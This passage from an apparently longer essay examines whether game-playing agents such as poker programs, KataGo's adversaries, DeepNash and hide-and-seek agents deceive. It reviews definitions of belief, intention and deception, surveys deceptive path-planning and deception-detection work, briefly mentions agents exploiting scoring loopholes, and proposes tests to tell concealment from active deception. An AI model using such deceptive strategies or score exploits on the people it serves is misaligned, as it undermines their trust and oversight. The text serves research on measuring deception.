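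When a league such as AlphaStar's fills with frozen earlier versions, an agent may learn to respond correctly to the league as a whole and wrongly to every member of it. Suppose half of the bettors an opponent meets never bluff and the other half bluff with every losing hand. Overall, one bet in three is a bluff, as at equilibrium, and an opponent that can't tell the bettors apart will learn to treat every bet as having a one-in-three chance of being a bluff. The true rate is zero for the first group and one half for the second. The opponent is right on average but systematically underestimates how often the second group bluffs. This resembles Crawford's sophisticated receiver, who chooses the best response to a mixed population.

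The frozen copies are also easy to exploit, because they can't learn. Each copy responds to the tricks that were common when its training stopped. A copy that calls only 30 per cent of bets loses an average of 40 cents to each bluff (0.7 − 0.3), however often the current agent bluffs.

Poker programs for two players can come very close to equilibrium. In 2015, Cepheus essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, the simplest form of poker that people play for money. No opponent could expect to beat it in a lifetime of play. *Commentary: Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Newall, 2018) examined Cepheus's opening decision as the first player. It folds about 17 per cent of hands and raises with nearly all the rest, so a raise reveals little about its hand. If it always raises its strongest hands, a raise increases the chance that it holds a hand in the top tenth from 10 per cent to only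 about 12.

When the other player raises again, Cepheus calls with almost every hand it has left. Like the bettor who bets with every hand, it reveals almost nothing about its cards by doing so. Polaris, an older and weaker program, raised a third time in 16 per cent of these cases, which gave its opponent more information. The professional Matt Hawrilenko, who came out ahead against Polaris in 2008, always called. Newall explains that poker theorists recommend playing many hands the same way to hide information. At this decision, at least, the strongest strategy relies much more on concealment than on bluffing.

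### The same bluff against people and copies

With more than two players, self-play isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which nevertheless learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em well enough to beat professionals, using self-play and no human games. Before it acts, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balances these choices so that its bets don't reveal which hand it has. As in the one-bet game, an opponent has to respond to its bluffs and its bets with strong hands in the same way.

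Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In one, a single copy played against five professionals. In the other, one professional at a time played against five copies, which could not see each other's cards. In this second setup, a copy could bluff both the professional and the other copies in the same hand.

A bluff can affect a program's copy and a person differently. Suppose that in the one-bet game, a program bluffs with half of its losing hands. Its copy has learned this rate, so a bluff lowers the copy's credence that the hand is a losing one from 1/2 to 1/3. A person who expects the program to be cautious and bluff with only one losing hand in ten would go from 1/2 to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09, and would nearly always fold. A person who expects it to bet every hand would stay at 1/2. The bluff misleads the copy slightly and the first person badly, but it only conceals the hand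 from the second person.

Pluribus doesn't adjust its play to particular opponents' habits, so it wouldn't single out the person who trusts it too much. It would make the same bet with the same probability against all three, and the difference would come entirely from what they had learned to expect.

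## Can a trained policy hold a false belief or intend one?

In the one-bet poker game, a copy that has learned how often the bettor bluffs plays like someone who thinks one in three bets is a bluff. Its network may contain no number that represents this chance, because it only had to learn to call half of the bets. On most philosophical accounts, a bluff can deceive the copy only if something about the copy counts as a belief. Many accounts also require the bettor to intend to cause a false belief.

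### What could count as a belief

Researchers can look for a belief in an agent's memory. Suppose they find a pattern in a seeker's memory that nearly always occurs when a hider is behind the left wall. If the pattern also occurs when the hider has slipped away to the right, the seeker seems to have a false belief about where the hider is. But a memory can carry information that the agent never uses. Baker and colleagues read the number of hidden boxes from their agents' memories, which showed that the information was there but not whether or how the agents used it.

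A value estimate, the network's prediction of how the game will end, is in some ways a better candidate for a belief. It can be checked against the result of the game, and many programs use it to choose their moves. However, it covers only the outcome, and a program that predicts a win may have no estimate of where the enemy army is.

A third option is to define belief by what the agent would do, without looking inside the network. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines an agent as believing a proposition if the agent acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

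Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong in nine games out of ten and weak in the rest, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. At equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the signaller is weak, the opponent counts as believing that it is strong, because the opponent holds off as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.

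This definition suits trained policies because an experimenter can often change what a policy observes and run it again. But it doesn't allow for degrees of belief. In the one-bet game, the opponent randomly folds to half of the bets and calls the rest. It acts as though it had seen a winning hand when it folds and a losing one when it calls, so under this definition it holds opposite beliefs from the same information. A credence of one third describes this opponent better.

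### A Go program that rated lost positions as won

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a program's mistakes can't come from hidden information. This makes Go a useful test of whether a network can hold a false belief. KataGo is an open-source Go program, trained by self-play, that plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead.

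In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs to beat KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won about 97 per cent of games against an unpatched KataGo that used enough search to be superhuman. Human amateurs easily beat both adversaries, so neither was winning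 through general skill at Go.

Wang and colleagues found that for most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo missed many chances to save the ring and that its estimate stayed high long after the game was irreversibly lost.

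If a value estimate can be a belief, this one looks false. KataGo's training complicates this, because the network learned to predict who would win games between copies of KataGo. A copy with the same weakness might never find the moves that capture the ring, so the estimate might have been correct for a game against a copy from that position. But KataGo was using the estimate to choose moves against a different opponent, and it was wrong for that game.

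It is less clear whether KataGo believed anything false about the ring itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn to recognise easily. In that case KataGo would have had a false belief about the position but no belief about the ring, like someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide and thinks a room full of it is safe. KataGo's developer suggested instead that the network had learned to use local features to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. If so, KataGo did misjudge the ring itself.

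Wang and colleagues compared the activity of KataGo's network on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The network therefore responds to something about the ring, but the results don't show whether this response amounts to a judgement that the ring is safe.

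### Correcting the mistake

A person who wrongly thinks a ring of stones is safe can usually correct the mistake after seeing a few examples. KataGo's developers began giving it examples in December 2022, starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring.

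Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and none of them held against a newly trained adversary.

| Defence | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | The adversary won 56 per cent of games with a larger, oblong ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, with training against each new adversary | The final adversary won 42 per cent |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | The adversary won 78 per cent |

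In all three tests the defended program searched extensively, examining 65,536 positions before each move. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and the program trained over nine rounds could beat every adversary it had trained against. But it lost to attacks using new rings that human players found barely different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. This supports the idea that the network lacks a general concept of a ring. It seems to learn separately that each kind of ring is dangerous.

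Another adversary exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones that it couldn't win back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues call the mistake strange, since KataGo trained under this rule and its input marks the forbidden moves. So a network can have a fact in its input and still not play accordingly.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates layers suited to local patterns with layers that compare distant parts of the board. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But these games came from the old attack, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

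KataGo's network was mistaken, but it is doubtful that it was deceived. Its high estimate was reasonable at first, because the adversary was playing badly, but the estimate didn't change when the position did. Mahon's definition covers causing someone to keep a false belief, but only by giving them misleading evidence, and everything that mattered about the ring was visible on the board. The adversary's play is like a trap in chess, which works because the opponent doesn't look far enough ahead.

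### Intending the opponent's response

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that doesn't depend on what a mind is like. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting if the outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

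The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of which things affect which. It contains the agent's decision, the facts that chance settles, and the agent's utility, which is a number for how well things turn out. An agent following policy π intends an outcome O, compared with some other policy π′, if

U(π) ≤ U(π′, with O fixed as it would be under π)

where U is the average utility. The outcome must also be needed for this, so if the inequality holds without fixing O, the agent doesn't intend O. This condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

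In the war game, the signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. If it always defends, it gets 3 points when strong and 2 when weak, so it averages

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9

An honest signaller would retreat when weak. The opponent would then attack, leaving the signaller with only 1 point in that case and an average of 2.8 overall. But if the opponent were certain not to attack, the honest policy would average 3. The signaller defends when weak only because this prevents an attack, so it intends to prevent one.

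Sahbane and colleagues build a definition of deception on this. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. The last condition, like Carson's, requires only that the deceiver lack the belief. A weak signaller meets all three conditions.

However, it meets them without changing what the opponent thinks. Strong and weak signallers both defend, so the opponent's credence that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9 after the choice. Relative to the prior, the weak signaller has only concealed its weakness. Sahbane and colleagues call this deception because their definition requires the signaller to cause the opponent's decision, but not the opponent's belief.

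An experimenter can test for an intention in this sense by fixing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was close by, so it did intend to get the coin.

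### A locked ramp and a chasing Scout

When hiders lock a ramp, they seem to intend to keep the seekers out of the fort, because locking it would gain them nothing if the seekers were going to stay out anyway. Hiders also began to lock ramps only after the seekers had learned to climb them, which supports this interpretation. But locking a ramp doesn't require the seekers to believe anything false, so on this account it is intentional obstruction, not deception.

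DeepNash's chase in Stratego comes much closer to deception. The opponent attacked the chasing Scout with a Spy, as one would attack a 10, and would hardly have done so after seeing that the piece was a Scout. They therefore count as believing that it was a 10, even if they thought the attack was a gamble, because the definition is based only on behavior. DeepNash's input identified the piece as a Scout, and DeepNash did not need to believe it was a 10 to chase with it.

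It is harder to say whether DeepNash intended the opponent's response. The chase would probably have been pointless if the opponent was going to run away and lose the Spy anyway. But the result of the behavioural test depends on whether we count only adaptation during a match or also adaptation through retraining. DeepNash's parameters didn't change during a match, so it could respond only to changes it could observe. If an experimenter secretly arranged for the opponent to lose the Spy anyway, DeepNash would make the same move as before. If the experimenter retrained DeepNash in a game where this always happened, the chase might disappear, but the training process would have produced that change.

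The same problem affects the locked ramp. The history of the hide-and-seek agents shows that training adapts hiders to what seekers can do, but not that a fully trained hider would leave a ramp alone in a game where the seekers couldn't climb.

In one-bet poker at equilibrium, bluffing and checking with a losing hand both earn nothing on average. Checking is as good as bluffing even if no outcome is guaranteed, so on this definition the bettor doesn't intend the opponent to fold. If the opponent instead folds six times in ten, a bluff earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars on average. A check would then be as good only if the opponent were going to give up the pot anyway, so the bettor now intends the fold, even though it makes the same bet with the same hand. A trained policy is rarely exactly at equilibrium, but it seems odd for its intentions to depend on how close it is.

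### Deception without a deceiver's mind

Researchers who study deception in games often don't define it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in one review of deceptive game algorithms gave no formal definition. Researchers who do define deception often choose a functional account, based on what the behaviour does rather than what the deceiver intends.

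In their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes a single accidental mistake, and the rest excludes a system that is trying to be accurate and failing. They leave out the system's own beliefs because it is hard to say whether AI systems have any. For managing risk, they think it matters more whether we would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a person.

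This definition avoids the question of whether the deceiver has a mind, but it still requires the victim to hold a false belief. It therefore works best when the victim is a person, since nobody doubts that people have beliefs. If the victim is a copy of the same network, the definition applies only if the copy can hold a false belief.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* calls a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, and the belief differs from the signaller's own. As the survey says, this definition avoids assumptions about intention, but its last condition depends on what the signaller believes. That condition also allows a receiver to be deceived into believing something true. For example, a program that wrongly "believes" an army is in the north may count as deceiving an opponent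 if it persuades them that the army is in the south, where it actually is.

Biologists and philosophers of biology have worked on functional accounts of deception for longer, because they wanted to describe fireflies and butterflies without assuming that insects have intentions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it makes a false state of the world seem more likely or the true one less likely. He calls it deception if the signal does this systematically, and if this benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

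Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that Skyrms's definition is too broad, since a signal can make something false seem more likely and still leave the receiver better informed overall. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's poker model has an example. When the first player bets with a hand in the worst ninth, the second player's credence that the hand is in the top two ninths wrongly rises from 2/9 to 2/3. But their credence that it is in the worst ninth also rises, from 1/9 to 1/3, and they correctly rule out everything in between. The total squared error across these three groups of hands falls from 1.28 to 0.89. So the bluff misinforms the second player on Skyrms's definition, even though it makes them more accurate by this measure.

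Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte count a behaviour as deceptive if its function is to misinform, whether or not the deceiver benefits. The primatologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne studied how apes and monkeys use ordinary behaviour in ways that others are likely to misread. Their categories of "tactical deception" include concealment, such as hiding something from a rival's view. A player who keeps an army out of sight could therefore be deceiving the opponent under their classification, as under Chisholm and Feehan's.

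### Why did the behaviour survive training?

Biologists usually identify a behaviour's function by asking why natural selection kept it. We can ask the same about a trained policy's behaviour. If the behaviour persisted in training because it misled opponents, its function is to mislead them. If it persisted for some other reason, any mistakes opponents make because of it are side effects.

Suppose that chasing an 8 with a Scout raises a player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when the opponent takes the Scout for a stronger piece, and lowers it by 5 points when they don't. If opponents make this mistake six times in ten, the chase gains

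0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4

points on average, so training will make it more common. If opponents never made the mistake, the chase would cost 5 points and training would remove it. The chase survives because it misleads. Locking a ramp works whatever the seekers believe, so it can't have survived by fooling them.

Robots that stopped lighting up near food pass a similar test for concealment, because stopping helped them only by keeping rivals from learning where the food was.

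The ring attack on KataGo gives unusually clear evidence about why a strategy survived. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must have learned its strategy because KataGo misjudged the resulting positions, not because the moves were good in themselves. This shows that the strategy exploits a mistake, but not that the strategy caused it.

If AlphaStar learned to feint by copying people, the training penalty for departing from human play could have preserved the feint even if no opponent in its league ever fell for it. The feint's function for AlphaStar would then be to resemble human play, even if the people it copied used it to fool their opponents.

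The selection test is also limited in self-play because it considers only the opponents a policy met in training, who may differ from those it meets later. If training kept a chase because it fooled copies of the policy, the chase still has the function of deceiving even when an expert sees through it. A move that never fooled a copy doesn't have that function, even if it happens to fool a person.

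### Ruses that take account of another's inferences

Two agents can deceive in the same way through very different computations. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, distinguish "model-free" deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, from "model-based" deception, in which it works out what another agent will infer and acts to change that inference. They classify the tricks of the Go program AlphaGo as model-free because it learned from self-play and had no separate model of its opponent. They add that such systems can be easy to trick, citing the attack on KataGo.

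Their own agents are a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange, losing 1 point per step, and eats it. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away both were, but doesn't know how much the buyer values each one. It then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices.

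Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and the apple 0.5, with the orange nine steps away and the apple one. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that anyone who walks nine steps for an orange must value it at about 9 or more, and charges 9, which leaves the buyer another 0.5, for a total of 1.

A more sophisticated buyer imagines how the seller will reason. It eats the apple, losing 0.5 points, so that the seller will think it prefers apples. If this brings the price of the orange down to 5, the buyer gains 4.5 points and ends up with 4. Its reward covers only the fruit, the walking and the price, with nothing added for misleading the seller.

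A still more sophisticated seller accounts for this trick. When the apple is very close, such a buyer will choose it whatever it prefers, so the seller ignores the choice. The buyer's walk to the apple then hides its preference without suggesting a false one, though the same walk would fool the simpler seller. A buyer that plans around this more sophisticated seller can gain very little more.

These agents show what modelling another's inferences adds, but because they calculate their strategies, they aren't evidence that trained networks reason like this. If someone told the sophisticated buyer that the prices were already fixed, it would walk to the orange at once. A buyer that had learned the trick by trial and error might keep eating apples until further training changed its habit, unless it had met fixed prices before. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would detect the sophisticated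 buyer's intention in a single game.

Most of the agents trained by self-play are closer to the second buyer. The hide-and-seek agents and DeepNash have no separate model of what an opponent will infer, though a network might learn something similar without anyone designing it. KataGo's adversary is somewhere in between. It models its victim by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it doesn't need to represent how KataGo evaluates the ring.

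### Too broad or too narrow?

Critics say functional accounts count far too much as deception. A moth the colour of bark survives because birds fail to notice it, and its colour persisted for this reason, yet calling the moth a deceiver sounds wrong to many people. If the moth deceives, so does every Stratego player whose 10 stands still among other unmoved pieces.

Defenders of these accounts can reply that concealment and active deception differ in what they lead the observer to think. The moth usually leaves the bird with no belief about a moth, while a harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes leads the bird to treat it as a wasp. Both traits survived because of their effect on birds, but only the hoverfly's is active deception. On this view, the unmoved 10 is a case of concealment, like the moth, and the chasing Scout is a case of active deception. This reply doesn't settle every case,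 since a bird that looks straight at the moth may mistake it for bark.

Deception is easier to distinguish from luck. If a hider leaves a box in an empty room once and a seeker wastes time searching there, the hider gains from the seeker's mistake, but we wouldn't want to call this deception. The example has none of the three signs in the 2025 survey that a false signal is more than a lucky error: the signal becomes more likely when it is more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes the receiver's belief and action.

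The survey then stretches its own definition by suggesting that an agent that exploits a loophole in its scoring rule can count as a signaller, with the scoring rule as the receiver. But a scoring rule adds up points and has no beliefs about the agent. On the stricter reading, the agent has exploited a flawed rule without deceiving anyone, except perhaps a person who takes the score as evidence of good work.

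Intentional accounts face the opposite complaint, that they excuse any agent too simple to intend anything. The robots that lit up away from food had 30 genes and made no plans, so they would not count as deceivers. The owner of a poker program that had won money by bluffing for years could say that it never deceived anyone, because it doesn't mean anything by its bets. Park and colleagues think such debates offer little comfort if the false beliefs do harm.

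Much of this complaint doesn't apply to Ward and colleagues' version, because their behavioural test measures only whether a system adapts when the outcome is fixed. They admit that this covers a very broad range of systems, and it can even find intentions that aren't there. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making an explosive, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, a naive use of the test would lead us to conclude that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

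People who think deception requires intention can also say that a simple agent misleads its victims without deceiving them, though the harm is no smaller. The distinction matters in practice when an opponent learns to ignore one bluff. A policy with only a fixed habit will keep making that bluff until training removes it, while an agent that is trying to produce a false belief may look for another way to do so in the same game.

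## How can one test whether a move hides or misleads?

Deception is easiest to test for when the experimenter also builds the opponent. Researchers who plan deceptive routes, for example, write a rule for how an observer guesses a traveller's destination, then look for a route that keeps the guess wrong for as long as possible. The observer's credences are numbers in a program, so the researchers can compare them before and after every step.

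### A traveller with two possible destinations

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an assassin's controller tries to work out which. Their observer assumes that travellers prefer short routes, so a destination becomes more likely the closer the traveller has come to it since setting out. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, write out the full formula for the observer's credence in destination g when the traveller is at n:

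P(g | n) = α × e^(−βX) / (1 + e^(−βX)), where X = d(n, g) − d(s, g)

Here d is the length of the shortest route between two points and s is the starting point. The number β sets how strongly the observer expects short routes, and α scales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a traveller moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid seven squares wide and five high. The traveller starts in the middle of the bottom row and is going to the top left corner, but as far as the observer knows, could be going to the top right. If β is 1 and the observer initially thinks both corners are equally likely, the formula gives these credences.

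| Position | Steps to the real destination | Steps to the other one | Credence in the real one | Credence in the other one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four squares straight up | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two squares to the right | 9 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

One can test whether a move hides or misleads by comparing what the observer believes after the move with what they believed at the start. A traveller who goes straight up and then turns left conceals the destination, because both destinations remain equally likely to the observer until the turn. This route takes seven steps, and no route is shorter. A traveller who starts with two squares to the right deceives the observer, because the wrong destination then seems much more likely, but this route takes eleven steps.

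Masters and Sardina instead call a step deceptive whenever the observer doesn't consider the real destination more likely than every other. Ties count, so their traveller is already deceptive before moving. A step counts as "showing the false" if the observer considers some wrong destination more likely than the real one. With more than two destinations, such a step can still make the observer more confident in the real one. For example, if five destinations are equally likely at first, a step might raise the real one from 20 to 30 per cent and a wrong one from 20 to 40.

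No route can deceive this observer all the way to the real destination. Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to the other destination, and c the distance between the two destinations. Any position closer to the real destination than (c + a − b)/2 reveals to the observer which destination is real. In the grid, this distance is (6 + 7 − 7)/2, or three steps.

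Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems, using maps from video games. Going to a false destination first kept the observer wrong or undecided up to this limit, but made the average route 74 per cent longer than the shortest. A search that avoided every revealing square did equally well with routes only 15 per cent longer. However, their observer is a formula that does not allow for deception. As they point out, a person who sees the traveller reach the false destination and keep going will realise at once that it was false, while the formula may still rate it the most likely destination.

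### Agents that people built to deceive

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, applied the same idea to agents that learn from reward. They first trained an agent for each possible destination to estimate how useful each action was for reaching it. One deceptive agent then considered only the actions that made progress towards its real destination and chose the one that left an observer most uncertain. Another mixed progress with "irrationality", meaning actions that made little sense for any destination.

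Both methods aim to hide the destination rather than suggest a wrong one. Liu and colleagues measured how far the agents misled the observer. They subtracted its credence in the real destination from its credence in the most likely wrong one, then averaged the difference over the route. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous agent −0.16, and two versions of the irrational agent −0.13 and about −0.01. Every score is negative, so on average the observer still favoured the real destination, though the ambiguous and irrational agents made it less sure. The more irrational version sometimes took a route more than four times as long as necessary.

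Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people, who knew that the traveller might be hiding its destination, and asked them to estimate how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the route, the participants did little better than chance. Early on, even the honest agent misled them on average, presumably because they suspected a trick and discounted the obvious destination. An honest route can therefore count as misleading when judged by suspicious people's estimates, even though it does not under the formula.

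Two formulas can also disagree, so a measure of deception is only as good as its model of the observer. In the grid, if the traveller goes two squares right and then up to the top row, it is one square from the wrong destination. The formula above gives that destination a credence of only 0.53, because it flattens out once the traveller has come much closer to both destinations. The formula that Liu and colleagues use, with a penalty of 1 per step and no discount for delay, gives 0.98.

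*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework, ℵ-IPOMDP, in which each agent keeps explicit probabilities for what type of player it faces. The victim has a false belief whenever it rates a wrong type as at least as likely as the true one. The paper also measures harm as the reward the victim received minus the reward it had expected.

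In the main example, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver considers two kinds of sender: those that offer amounts at random, and those that want to keep as much as they can above some minimum. Refusing a low offer makes the second kind offer more but has no effect on the first. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts whatever comes next, so the sender sharply reduces its later offers. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

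Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to notice that something was wrong without working out what. The receiver checked whether the offers and its own earnings looked typical of any sender it knew about, and stopped cooperating if they didn't. This cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent, but the receiver sometimes punished senders that really were random.

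An observer may also look only now and then, as in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025). The observer then learns only from the moments when it is looking.

All of these agents deceive because their designers either built them to deceive or gave them the means to take another agent's beliefs into account when planning. Studying them provides ways to measure deception, but no evidence that it emerges in agents rewarded only for winning.

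### Four tests for behaviour nobody designed

An agent such as DeepNash comes with no record of what its opponent believes, so an experimenter has to change the game and see how the move's advantage shifts. A move's advantage is how much better the player does with it than with the best alternative. Four changes to the game seem useful.

- **Blinding.** The opponent can't see the cue, but the game is otherwise the same.
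- **Disclosure.** The opponent learns the hidden fact.
- **Dummy.** The move looks the same but loses its physical effect.
- **Retraining.** A new policy trains against opponents that the cue can't mislead, but that are otherwise just as ignorant as before.

No published experiment appears to have used any of these tests to tell hiding from misleading in the hide-and-seek agents, AlphaStar or a Stratego program. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did something close to blinding with language agents. When they let a trained buyer make offers but send no messages, it lost most of its advantage. The experiment with robots that competed for food is roughly equivalent to retraining, since groups of identical robots, which gained nothing by misleading each other, evolved useful light signals instead.

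The example of the family on holiday shows what to expect. A bolt keeps out even a burglar who can't see it or who knows the house is empty, but a broken bolt doesn't stop anyone who tries the door. Keeping quiet about the trip stops working once the burglar hears of it. The lamp on a timer also stops working then, and it has no effect on a burglar who can't see it.

| Test | Obstruction | Concealment | Active deception |
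|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Advantage remains | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears |
| Disclosure | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears | Advantage disappears |
| Dummy | Advantage disappears once the opponent tries to get past | Advantage remains while the fact stays hidden | Advantage remains |
| Retraining | Policy learns the move again | Policy learns the move again | Policy doesn't learn the move again |

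In a clean case, blinding and disclosure are enough to tell the three apart, and the dummy test provides a second check. Retraining shows why a policy learned a move but not how the move works now, since a bluff may keep fooling an opponent long after the reason for learning it has gone.

Real moves will often both hide and mislead, so the size of the change in win rate matters. If a move raises a player's win rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and blinding the opponent to the cue lowers it to 57, then about three of the ten points came from the cue. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 4,200 games under each condition.

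The tests also need controls. A network given strange inputs may just play badly, and one given a useful fact may not use it, as KataGo failed to use the marks on forbidden moves. An experimenter should therefore make the same change both where it ought to matter and where it ought not to.

### A ramp, an army and a Scout

For the locked ramp, blinding means removing the ramp and its lock from the seekers' observations, and disclosure means giving the seekers a complete map. Neither should help them, because they still can't move the ramp. The hiders' first strategy, running out of view, is a good control because a map should defeat it. If the map doesn't defeat it, the seekers can't read the map, and we can't conclude anything from their failure to move the ramp.

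The dummy test can mislead. The experimenter would show the seekers a ramp that appears locked but secretly allow them to move it. If they try, they will drag it to the fort and get in. But seekers that have never moved a locked ramp may have learned not to try. The hiders would then keep their advantage and the lock would look like a bluff, even though the experimenter had created the deception by making a false lock look real. The seekers should have some further training with the false lock before anyone draws a conclusion.

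One could retrain the agents with seekers that always have the map. The hiders should still learn to lock ramps, but they might no longer learn to run behind walls. The experiment is practical because OpenAI has released the game, and training in its standard set-up took 34 hours to reach the ramp defence.

Three tests could help show whether the supposed StarCraft feint is a feint or harassment. In the blinding test, the defender can't see the marching group and stays where it is, so a feint gains nothing and the real attack meets every defender. Harassment would do more damage than usual because nobody comes to stop it. In the disclosure test, the defender also sees the main army and can prepare for it. For a dummy test, a Sentry can create hallucinated units that do no damage. A feint should work as well with these as with real units if the defender can't tell them apart, while harassment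 should fail.

The results of retraining AlphaStar would be hard to interpret, since it might keep a feint just because human players use it. Outsiders can't run the other tests unless DeepMind provides the trained network.

Generals.io, a much simpler war game with fog of war, is a better place to start. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to play both sides, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server, and beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67.

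A player wins by capturing the opponent's base, and sees only the squares next to their own territory. Straka and colleagues note that in this game a feint towards one side can mask an attack on the other, but they don't report whether their agent feints. A public scoreboard shows the size of each army but not its location, so a player can mislead an opponent about an army's position more easily than about its strength. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. Their games last about 730 turns, so running a few thousand takes little computing, even though the network takes far longer to choose moves than the simulator does to carry them out.

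In Stratego, DeepNash's Scout chased an 8 that it couldn't have beaten, which is already close to a dummy test. The opponent responded even though the Scout posed no real threat, which rules out obstruction. A disclosure test would turn the Scout face up, as after a battle. Presumably the 8 would then stop running and the Spy would stay away.

That leaves blinding as the way to tell concealment from deception, and Ataraxos suggests how to do it. An experimenter could erase the record of the chasing piece's behaviour from the program's input while keeping the piece's rank hidden. If the opponent's Spy then attacks much less often, the chase worked as a cue. The blinding would be incomplete, because the opponent would still see the piece's current position.

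The same method might settle the harder case, in which the unidentified 9 did not attack a 6. If DeepNash gained only by keeping the 9's rank secret, erasing the record that it declined to attack should make no difference. If the opponent then becomes more careful around the piece, part of the gain came from making it look weak. DeepNash no longer runs, so the experimenter would have to find similar positions in Ataraxos's games. Retraining Ataraxos without records of declined attacks would show whether it learned to bluff because of them, but would cost roughly as much as the original training.

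### Measuring the change in credence

These tests can show that a move works through what the opponent sees, but not that the opponent ends up with a false belief. A defender may march towards a feint only as a precaution. To find out whether a move misled the opponent, we need to estimate the opponent's credence before and after the move.

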